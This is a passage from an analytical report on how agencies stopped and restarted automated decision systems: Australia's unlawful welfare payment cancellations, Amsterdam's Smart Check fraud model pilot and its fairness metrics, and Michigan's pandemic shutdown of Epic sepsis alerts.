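The software could not produce the lawful result in the last row because recording the failure was enough to cancel the payment. The cancellations in the second row were also unlawful, even though the outcome looks right, because nobody had made the judgement the law required. The error therefore affected all 985 cancellations under the provision, not only the harsh ones.

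A person had looked at each of these cases, as in HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries. The Australian officers could prevent a cancellation by accepting the job seeker's excuse, but they were applying the legal test from before 2022. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making warns against software that constrains staff in using a discretion or leads them to overlook something they must legally consider, and the Ombudsman found that the penalty system did both. The guide also advises agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice, since Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally.

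DEWR later re-examined the cancellations for all 964 people. *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* says that DEWR repaid people if the original decision had left out relevant information that was already in the agencies' files. By December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Some of those people might have lost their payments anyway after a proper decision, but two-thirds is far too many for the judgement missing from the original decisions to have been a formality.

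First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of those using the providers' services. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading. An officer asking the second question might have weighed these circumstances.

### What each team assumed about the others

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was not meant to change anything, only "to better reflect existing practice". The explanatory memorandum that accompanied the bill supports this account of the intention. But it also describes a power not to cancel where the penalty was "not the appropriate response to the person's failure". Parliament had therefore enacted a broad discretion, regardless of how the department expected to use it.

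Services Australia came close to catching the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021 it read the draft bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that a meeting was "critically important". It met with DEWR four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood there would be no impact on Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the agency could produce no record of how it had satisfied itself on this point. The bill, which contained many larger measures, went to Parliament a month later.

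DEWR's policy team knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and thought the legal team knew it too. The legal team knew what the new wording implied and thought the policy team also understood it, so neither asked for a change to the software. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

The later checks relied on the same assumption. Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code and workflows matched its business rules, the department's own description of what the software should do. Those rules still required cancellation, so the software passed. The Ombudsman could not establish that these tests had ever compared the system with the law. Services Australia's quality-checking program looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but the agency's staff believed that it supported the automatic cancellations.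 Services Australia's agreement with DEWR also required it to supply case studies of penalties on request, but these would probably have shown officers following the procedure correctly.

The Ombudsman's guide recommends starting tests from the legislative rules. In this case, one fictional file would have been enough, showing the job seeker who comes in the afternoon without a reasonable excuse and giving "payment continues" as the expected result. The software would have failed that test on 8 April 2022. The guide also recommends testing whenever someone modifies the system, but that would not have helped because DEWR had modified nothing. An agency also needs to repeat its tests when the law changes.

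In response to the Ombudsman, the two agencies have agreed a protocol that sets out each agency's responsibilities when they develop legislation, including whom they must consult.

### Five software errors

The unlawful cancellations came from software that worked as built. The system also had five errors in which it did something DEWR had not intended.

| | What the software did | Began | Found | Fixed | People affected |
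|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, including error 2 |
| 2 | Did the same after a change of policy | December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | Counted under error 1 |
| 3 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit | With the repair of errors 1 and 2 | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
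| 4 | Moved people into the Penalty Zone before their assessment had finished | July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| 5 | Started the four-week deadline for reconnecting too early | December 2020 | September 2024 | Before October 2026 | Disputed |

DEWR's technical staff found the first error in April 2020, but the repair came more than three years later. DEWR says it misjudged the problem because the government had paused mutual obligations during the pandemic, and it recognised the impact only in July 2023. The repair created the third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. DEWR has repaid about A$1.23 million to roughly 1,280 of the 1,326 people affected by the first four errors.

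The fifth error may have affected far more people than all the system's other failures combined. Someone who misses a task gets a first notice. If they do not respond within the resolution time, their payment is put on hold and they get a second notice telling them how to reconnect. By law, they have four weeks from the second notice to do so, but the software counted 28 days from the first, which shortened the deadline by two days. The government has since lengthened the resolution time from two business days to five, so without a repair people could have lost about a week.

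Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement by five welfare and legal groups, cites this estimate and puts cancellations under this provision at more than 80,000 in a single year. At that rate, about 304,000 cancellations would have occurred between December 2020 and September 2024, so the estimate seems to include nearly everyone whose payment ended under the provision. That may be legally correct, since a decision made before the legal deadline may be invalid whatever happens afterwards. But it overstates how many people would otherwise have kept their payments, because many would not have reconnected in the last two days either. DEWR has not published a total.

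### How much legal doubt should stop a system

Australia had recently seen a much larger failure of automated welfare decisions. From 2015, the Robodebt scheme divided benefit recipients' annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment when the result did not match the income they had reported for each one. This method had no legal basis and produced false debts for people with irregular work. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its report on 7 July 2023. The Ombudsman quotes its finding that the removal of "the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

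Two months after that report, in September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue said the job seeker cancellations might be unlawful. They were the first to notice since the law took effect. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice. It received a draft in March 2024, and on 4 July 2024 the Secretary, Natalie James, stopped the cancellations under section 42AF(2). The final advice arrived in September.

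If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning and between 115 and 150 came after the draft advice.

The Ombudsman thinks it is unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He thinks that by March 2024 the draft had given that risk "a high level of certainty" and DEWR should have acted without delay. He concludes that DEWR passed the risk of being wrong on to job seekers. He also objects that many weeks, and on one occasion several months, went by without substantive progress.

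DEWR has accepted all of his recommendations but gives a different account of the timing. James told the Senate in February 2025 that it "became clear" in July 2024 that the decisions might not be valid, and that the department then stopped them immediately. In DEWR's favour, it did not wait for the final advice, and it had held meetings and discussions with its advisers in the preceding months. But the standard that James set out in the same statement points to an earlier date. She said that "reasonable concerns" about lawfulness gave her a duty to change the system, and that she could pause decisions if she was unable to change it quickly. A draft from the department's own legal advisers seems a good reason for concern.

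James also told senators that she would not stop the whole framework because she was not free to withhold decisions that social security law obliged her to take, according to InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts*. Her argument is strong where a law uses "must", because an official who stops applying such a law on mere suspicion is overriding Parliament. It is much weaker for section 42AF(2), where Parliament had replaced "must" with "may". Permanently refusing to use a discretionary power might also raise legal problems, but a pause of a few months while lawyers finish their advice is easier to defend.

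The choice can be put as a comparison of two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the cancellations are unlawful, *H* the harm to a person from an unlawful one, and *B* the cost to the government of continuing a payment that it could lawfully have ended. Stopping is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm and the cost are equal, the department should stop once unlawfulness is more likely than not. If losing a month's income harms a person below the poverty line three times as much as losing the same amount harms the Treasury, the threshold drops to a 25% chance of unlawfulness. As the Ombudsman describes it, the March draft meets both thresholds. The September warning might meet the lower one, depending on how firmly the lawyers worded it.

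Stopping would also have cost the government little. The system was cancelling about 37 payments a month, worth about A$1,450 each, so stopping would have added about A$53,000 a month to spending. That estimate leaves out any increase in missed appointments from removing the final penalty, but payment suspensions and the two smaller penalties remained in force when DEWR did stop the cancellations.

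DEWR had no incident trigger that set out in advance when to stop an automated penalty. A rule could, for example, have required staff to send any written legal warning about such a penalty to the Secretary within a week, and to stop the penalty if a draft legal opinion went against the department, until the final opinion arrived. The Ombudsman recommended a plan for finding and correcting errors with large and immediate effects, but did not say how much doubt should halt a system.

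### Stopping one legal power at a time

DEWR never suspended the whole framework. It stopped individual legal powers as it found problems with them.

| Section | What it allows | Stopped | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42AF(2)(d) | Cancelling payments for persistently missing tasks | 4 July 2024 | Stopped |
| 42AM | Cancelling payments of people who do not reconnect within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Running again |
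| 42AH | Cancelling or withholding payments from people who leave a job voluntarily or lose it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Stopped |
| 42AF(2)(c) | Reducing payments for persistently missing tasks | 6 March 2025 | Stopped |
| 42AG(1)(a) | Payment suspensions for refusing a suitable job | After mid-2025 | Running again |
| 42AG(1)(b) | Cancelling payments for refusing a suitable job | After mid-2025 | Stopped |

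This approach limited each suspension to a power that DEWR had reason to doubt. It also meant that people kept losing money under one provision while DEWR examined it for faults it had already found in a neighbouring one. When DEWR announced the March 2025 pauses, the failures behind them had affected more than 10,000 people, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025).

DEWR did not publicly announce the first pause in July 2024. It first mentioned the pause publicly in a note in its quarterly statistics on 28 November, one day after its staff had briefed the Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman says DEWR should have told his office in July. People whose payments DEWR had already cancelled could have sought help months sooner if they had known about the pause.

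An order to stop also has to reach the software. After the Secretary had ordered a halt to cancellations, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under section 42AM. Deloitte found these cancellations in the official figures for October to December 2024, the quarter after DEWR had stopped using that section. Analysts using STPA look for this kind of failure, in which a correct command does not take effect. Somebody could have checked the next day whether cancellations had dropped to zero.

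Payment suspensions continued after cancellations stopped. According to Deloitte, about 195,000 people had their payments suspended in that quarter. DEWR says that 90% of suspensions end before the next payment is due. If that share held for these people, roughly 19,000 still received their money late. The Antipoverty Centre points out in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* that, with cancellations off, a person who does not reconnect can remain without payment indefinitely, and argues that this is hardly better than cancellation. The group is right about the immediate hardship, since either way the person has no money for rent. But a person can recover a suspended payment by reconnecting, whereas a cancelled payment requires a new claim.

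### Deloitte's review

The government commissioned Deloitte to examine the framework's software between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte concluded that nobody could give assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the system's decisions. The software had become increasingly unstable, its logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law, and successive changes had harmed job seekers in ways DEWR had not anticipated.

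Deloitte's review covered only part of the workflow. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that it excluded Services Australia's systems and all decisions by people. The missing judgement under section 42AF(2) fell at the boundary between the software and the officers' work. Deloitte also stated that it was not giving legal advice or an opinion under Australian auditing standards, so its work was narrower than an audit of the whole process.

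The published review contained dozens of wrong citations, including invented references generated by AI, and Deloitte repaid A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee, according to *The Australian Financial Review*'s *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). In a letter of apology to James, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed its review procedures. It issued a corrected version in September 2025, and another followed in February 2026. Deloitte maintains that the September corrections did not affect its findings. The errors are a good reason not to rely on the report's references to academic literature. They matter less for its main conclusion, because the Ombudsman separately found a mismatch between the software and the law, and DEWR has acknowledged one.

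### The restart in October 2026

The Ombudsman recommended in August 2025 that cancellations under section 42AF(2) not resume until the Secretary was satisfied that DEWR had corrected the known errors and that its policies, processes and systems would keep future cancellations lawful. James's successor, Duggan, adopted a similar condition for all the paused powers. He wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that each would resume only once he was satisfied that staff and software would comply with the law. For the first two powers, this depended on completing software tests and improving the guidance for decision-makers.

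Since 26 October 2026, payments can again end if a person does not reconnect within four weeks, and DEWR can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* lists the repairs to the cancellation process. The software now uses the correct dates and sends the reconnection notices as intended, and the notices explain what the person has to do, by when, and how to ask for a review.

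DEWR expects the other powers to return in early 2027. They need more work because the government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process and proper use of discretion where the law requires it. This requires changes to officers' work as well as to the software's calculations.

The restart therefore begins with the power that was easier to repair, section 42AM, which is also the most heavily used. It was used to cancel payments more than 80,000 times a year, about 180 times as often as section 42AF(2)(d). A fault that the tests missed could therefore affect many people quickly. HMRC limited this risk by capping the number of new Child Benefit enquiries, whereas DEWR staged its restart by legal provision.

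The restart condition is weak in one respect. It depends on the judgement of the head of the department that runs the system, and it includes no published figure, such as a maximum error rate in a sample of cases. A week before the restart, the five groups behind the Antipoverty Centre statement, all members of DEWR's own reference group for the framework, said the department had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. They want the government to abolish the framework, but someone who supports penalties for job seekers has just as much reason to want evidence that the department's decisions will be lawful.

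They also said that people routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's customer service line for help with unfair penalties. DEWR gives out the same number for questions about the restart and for complaints. Correct dates in the software are of limited use to someone who cannot get through to dispute a penalty before the deadline, so a stress test of the restart would have to include the telephone line at the volume of calls that renewed cancellations could bring.

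The Antipoverty Centre also objects, in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), that the resumed cancellations can happen without human oversight. Economic Justice Australia wants a person to consider the circumstances before any decision that takes away income support. DEWR is reserving its additional human decision-making for the powers that are still paused. Human decisions would cost more for 80,000 cases a year than for a few hundred, and they would help only if the officer had the right question to answer and good information about the person. The Ombudsman found in his second report that providers were giving Services Australia too little information for its assessments and investigations.

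Compensation is still incomplete. By 1 December 2025 DEWR had repaid A$872,964 to 604 of the 964 people. The average was A$1,445, which is about four weeks of benefit and leaves little to cover consequences such as missed rent. DEWR did not immediately offer compensation to roughly 310 people. They had to supply more information about events up to three years earlier, and only 54 had done so. The Ombudsman called this neither fair nor reasonable, because it made job seekers gather evidence about the agencies' error.

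Since October 2026, DEWR has instead used its own data to invite people in batches to claim, though an invitation does not guarantee a payment. Claims can cover non-financial loss as well as lost money. DEWR lists section 42AM cancellations from 7 December 2020 to 31 December 2025 as potentially eligible, a period that extends 15 months beyond the official pause.

One safeguard that Parliament required in 2022 was still missing when the cancellations resumed. The act that changed "must" to "may" also obliged the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with binding rules on matters such as natural justice, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services, but it set no deadline. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then put it aside after the Robodebt report so that it would match new government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman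 replied that DEWR could have adopted the rules and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when use of the two powers resumed the following month.

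## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a pilot that ended in a decision to stop

Amsterdam piloted a welfare fraud model on live applications in 2023 and then dropped it without rolling it out. The city had measured how often people in different groups were wrongly suspected, which HMRC did not do in its Child Benefit pilot. Amsterdam had also tested the caseworkers whose screening the model would replace. The people involved still disagree about whether the pilot failed, partly because the city had published aims for it but no threshold for passing.

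### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the city's investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the person's home unannounced, and the money may arrive late. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists.

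In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's initial review. People must repay any benefit they were not entitled to, and the city wanted to keep them out of this debt more than it wanted to catch fraudsters, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

The model used 15 data points about each applicant, covering home address, housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine. *InterpretML* (2019) describes this type of model, which learns separately how each data point raises or lowers the score, then adds up those effects and the effects of some pairs of data points. Because the score is a sum, staff can see how much each item, such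 as the number of registered addresses, contributed to it.

Smart Check labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, describes the steps that followed. One enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. Income staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city concluded that there was no automated decision-making. That is reasonable for the final decision on the benefit, but the model largely determined whom the enforcement officers looked at.

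The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. City staff had labelled which of these were worth investigating, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could learn the staff's prejudices as well as their skill. The cases were also unrepresentative. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

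### Aims and measures of fairness

On openresearch.amsterdam, the city lists four goals for the pilot: to detect more of the unlawful applications, lower the proportion of false positives, reduce bias, and make the process more transparent and explainable. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model flags when there is nothing to investigate. According to internal documents, the model should also lead to fewer investigations than the caseworkers' screening did, and a larger share of them should find errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

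"Reduce bias" can mean several things, and a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Staff could use a decision tree in the city's guide, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), to choose a measure. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the model before any correction.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
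| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last it treated Dutch applicants worse, since its flags on them were more often wrong.

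Amsterdam chose the false positive share. It reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, so every group should bear an equal part of that harm, and that the false discovery rate is more a measure of the model's efficiency. The false positive share was also easier to calculate, because the city had to investigate only the people the model flagged. For the false positive rate, it would also have had to know how many of the others gave no cause for investigation.

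But the measure ignores how many people in each group could be wrongly flagged. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, making the two groups equal by its own measure, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant.

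The conflict with the last row is arithmetic, because the false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If two groups have equal false positive shares and the model flags one group more often, its flags must be wrong less often for that group. If the groups differ in how many cases deserve investigation, a model that flags anyone wrongly cannot close all four gaps at once. Even a model that made no mistakes would flag the two groups at different rates.

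Dutch practice has since moved towards a different measure. In June 2026 the standards body NEN published a voluntary guideline for profiling algorithms in government, which 35 organisations helped to write. TNO, a research institute that took part, reports in *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) that the guideline's minimum requirements include demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Under the guideline, a public body must justify a significant gap between groups or revise its approach. Amsterdam would therefore have had to explain the gap between 53% and 35% in the first row even if wrong flags had been equally common in both groups.

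### The first bias test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

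The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases carried the "investigation-worthy" label. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 50/60 and each of the 40 a weight of 50/40 makes both groups count as if half their cases had the label. The unlabelled cases are weighted up for non-Western applicants and down for Western ones. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble, even though the data doesn't include anyone's nationality. These figures are invented, but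 the city shifted the weights in the same directions.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, as the city had intended. The city had not tried to correct anything else, and men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

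Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that equality between two large groups could hide unfairness within them, for example towards women with a migration background. Such unfairness is hard to find because dividing the groups further leaves fewer people in each.

In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Before the pilot finished, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register listed better detection and more equal treatment as advantages of the new method. The same entry described the pilot as a way to find out whether the method was better.

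### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023, starting in April or June and ending in July or August, depending on the source.

The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city wanted fewer investigations, and that its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers'.

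The model probably flagged too many applications because a smaller share of live applications than of training cases deserved investigation. If half of the training cases deserved investigation, and the model's scores were accurate for such cases, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case deserved investigation. If only 7% of live applications deserved it and nothing else had changed, the same score meant a chance of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to get back to 56%. These figures are rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, but Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

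The bias is harder to explain, and raising the threshold would not necessarily have fixed it. Reweighting changes what a model learns from old cases but does not guarantee equal results among new applicants in different circumstances. The correction may also have gone too far, and some of the reversal may be due to chance.

Suppose the model flagged 300 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly, and half of all applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean about 82 wrongly flagged women and 68 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in five. A 22% gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the model had wrongly flagged more than 300 people. The earlier finding on non-Western applicants is more reliable because the gap was much larger and the applications covered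 almost a year.

### Comparing the model with caseworkers

Two of the four goals required a comparison with the existing way of working, but accounts of that comparison conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The procedure in the public register may explain the difference. Staff saw every application, but they saw the flagged ones after the model had labelled them. A review by an officer who knows the label does not show what the officer would have decided without the model.

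If that is right, the city could compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier record on other applicants. Any difference might then come from who applied in 2023.

In a better design, the model and a caseworker would have labelled every application without seeing each other's answer. Only the applications on which they disagreed could show which was better, so investigators would have checked all of these without knowing who had raised the flag. The city would then have learned how many errors each side catches that the other misses, and how many people each wrongly flags. Checking a random sample of the applications that neither flagged would have shown what both overlook. This would have required extra investigations, including some of people nobody suspected, but the city had already shown before the pilot that it could re-investigate cases without consequences for the applicant.

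### Two accounts of the ending

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs and a member of the city's executive, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The live trial had already ended, so his decision ruled out extending it or developing the model further. The council agreed on 17 April 2024.

The city reports on its project page at openresearch.amsterdam that the pilot gave positive results on the chosen measures. The model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to the page, the decision lay with the council, which shared the concerns of the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives. The Participation Council had called for an end to the project in March 2022 because it considered the use of so much personal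 data disproportionate when, by its figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the team removed variables such as year of birth but continued the project. In early November 2023, De Zwart also advised the city to stop because he saw an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and too little proof that the model was useful.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective", though it too mentions mounting political pressure.

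The two accounts of performance cannot both be right if they count false positives the same way, because a model that flags more people and is right about as often as before must also flag more people wrongly. The city may have counted false positives only after the enforcement officer's first check, which would have removed some of them, but its page gives neither a definition nor figures. Lighthouse Reports had the results broken down by group, so its account is better supported, although the city ran the calculations itself for privacy reasons and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier numbers.

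The city more carefully called the findings on bias "inconclusive". The pilot gave good reason to worry about bias against women and Dutch applicants, but probably included too few cases to settle the matter. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing.

### How far the stop followed criteria set in advance

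Avoiding bias was one of the four goals, and the team had known since the first test that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias. Groot Wassink cited this same concern when the pilot ended, saying the city could not be certain of meeting the condition that the model must not discriminate unintentionally.

All four goals give only a direction, such as "decrease" or "increase". To turn them into criteria, the city would have had to say how large a gap it would accept, how many applications it needed to measure one, and what it would do if the result was unclear. On 10 October 2023, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive accepted its audit office's advice to discuss with the council how much certainty to seek when excluding bias from algorithms, and promised proposals for the first half of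 2024. The letter does not mention Smart Check, but it shows that the city had no general standard of certainty six weeks before the alderman applied one. If the alderman meant his condition literally, the model could not have met it, because no sample can provide complete certainty.

A usable rule might have required the city to continue only if it had enough data to detect a 22% gap between men and women and did not find one. On the assumptions used above, an 80% chance of detecting such a gap requires about 7,700 applications. At the pilot's pace, the city would have needed another 11 to 19 months, so de Koning asked for a reasonable amount of time. But somebody should have done this calculation before the pilot, because it would have shown that a few months was too short to answer the question.

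Council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on its aims. Politics still influenced the decision to stop. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

Stopping was still a sensible way to resolve the doubt. The model had not shown that it found more errors than the caseworkers, so the city gave up little by withdrawing it, and continuing would have meant testing it on people who depend on welfare. DEWR, by contrast, faced doubts about whether its cancellations were lawful and left the risk with job seekers for almost ten months. Amsterdam also had an easy fallback, because its caseworkers could resume their screening. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said of using AI to evaluate applicants,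 "We're not going to do that anymore," and the city set no condition for restarting.

### The return to biased caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city has gone back to a process that its own test found biased against women and Dutch nationals. He finds stopping "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and points out that nobody tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city executive had written in October 2023 that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias.

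Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the group had always maintained this. But she and other advocates wanted the city to address living costs, paperwork and its distrust of claimants. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

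Caseworkers vary in their judgments, so one may suspect an applicant whom another would assess fairly. A model applies the same mistake to everyone, but that consistency also makes it easier to test and correct. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model.

Berkers and Chen are right that returning to the caseworkers is a choice that also harms people. That harm would be a reason to use Smart Check if the pilot had shown smaller gaps or better detection than the caseworkers achieve, but it showed neither. It is a stronger reason to keep testing the caseworkers. The city can do this without a model by having investigators re-examine a random sample of their decisions. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

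## A hospital sepsis alarm switched off during the pandemic

Amsterdam lost little by dropping its model, because caseworkers could resume the screening. Switching off a hospital alarm is riskier, because a patient may go untreated without the alert.

The University of Michigan's hospital took that risk in April 2020, when it stopped the alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model. The hospital used the model to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. As COVID-19 patients began to fill the wards, nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. This was a case of drift, because the patients had changed while the software had stayed the same.

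### From a score to a bedside check

More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released the model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses data from a patient's electronic record, including any antibiotic orders, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours.

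At Michigan, a score of 6 or more set off an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital's operations committee chose this threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. After an alert, a nurse or doctor had to judge whether the patient might have sepsis. They could order blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), or start antibiotics and fluids.

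A threshold of 6 produces many false alarms by design. If Singh's reading of the score is right, 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital accepts this because sepsis can kill quickly and a check takes only minutes, but this works only while staff have time for the checks.

### The stop in April 2020

The alerts ran for three to four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 admission, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Nurses noticed the problem first, and Singh recalls that they described the number of alerts as feeling "untenable". No numerical incident trigger appears in the published accounts.

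*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee, which Singh chaired, took the model out of use. HMRC had no comparable body with authority over its Child Benefit checks.

The committee stopped the alerts, but the software evidently kept producing scores in the background, because Kamran and colleagues later analysed Michigan's scores up to December 2020. Suspending a system this way is useful because the hospital can keep checking whether the scores have become reliable again.

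Neither account of the shutdown mentions a formal fallback. Nurses and doctors still looked for sepsis themselves and ordered tests when they suspected it. They were already doing most of this work. In 85% of the Michigan hospital stays with sepsis between 2018 and 2020, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

Michigan later resumed the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that it was using the original model for live alerts until it introduced version 2, whose study data begin in November 2024. The published accounts give no date or condition for the restart. The 2021 study of alerts describes the stop as a pause, but Singh and his co-authors wrote in the letter that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model.

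Accounts also differ on the cause of the additional alerts. Finlayson and colleagues blame dataset shift, the clinical researchers' term for drift. COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial sepsis, so fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, and a study of nine other hospitals found that the model did worse where patients had more illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the patients really were sicker. Nobody published a count of correct and false alerts for those weeks.

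### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether the nurses' impression matched the data and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

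The last column of the table converts their results to a hospital with 500 patients.

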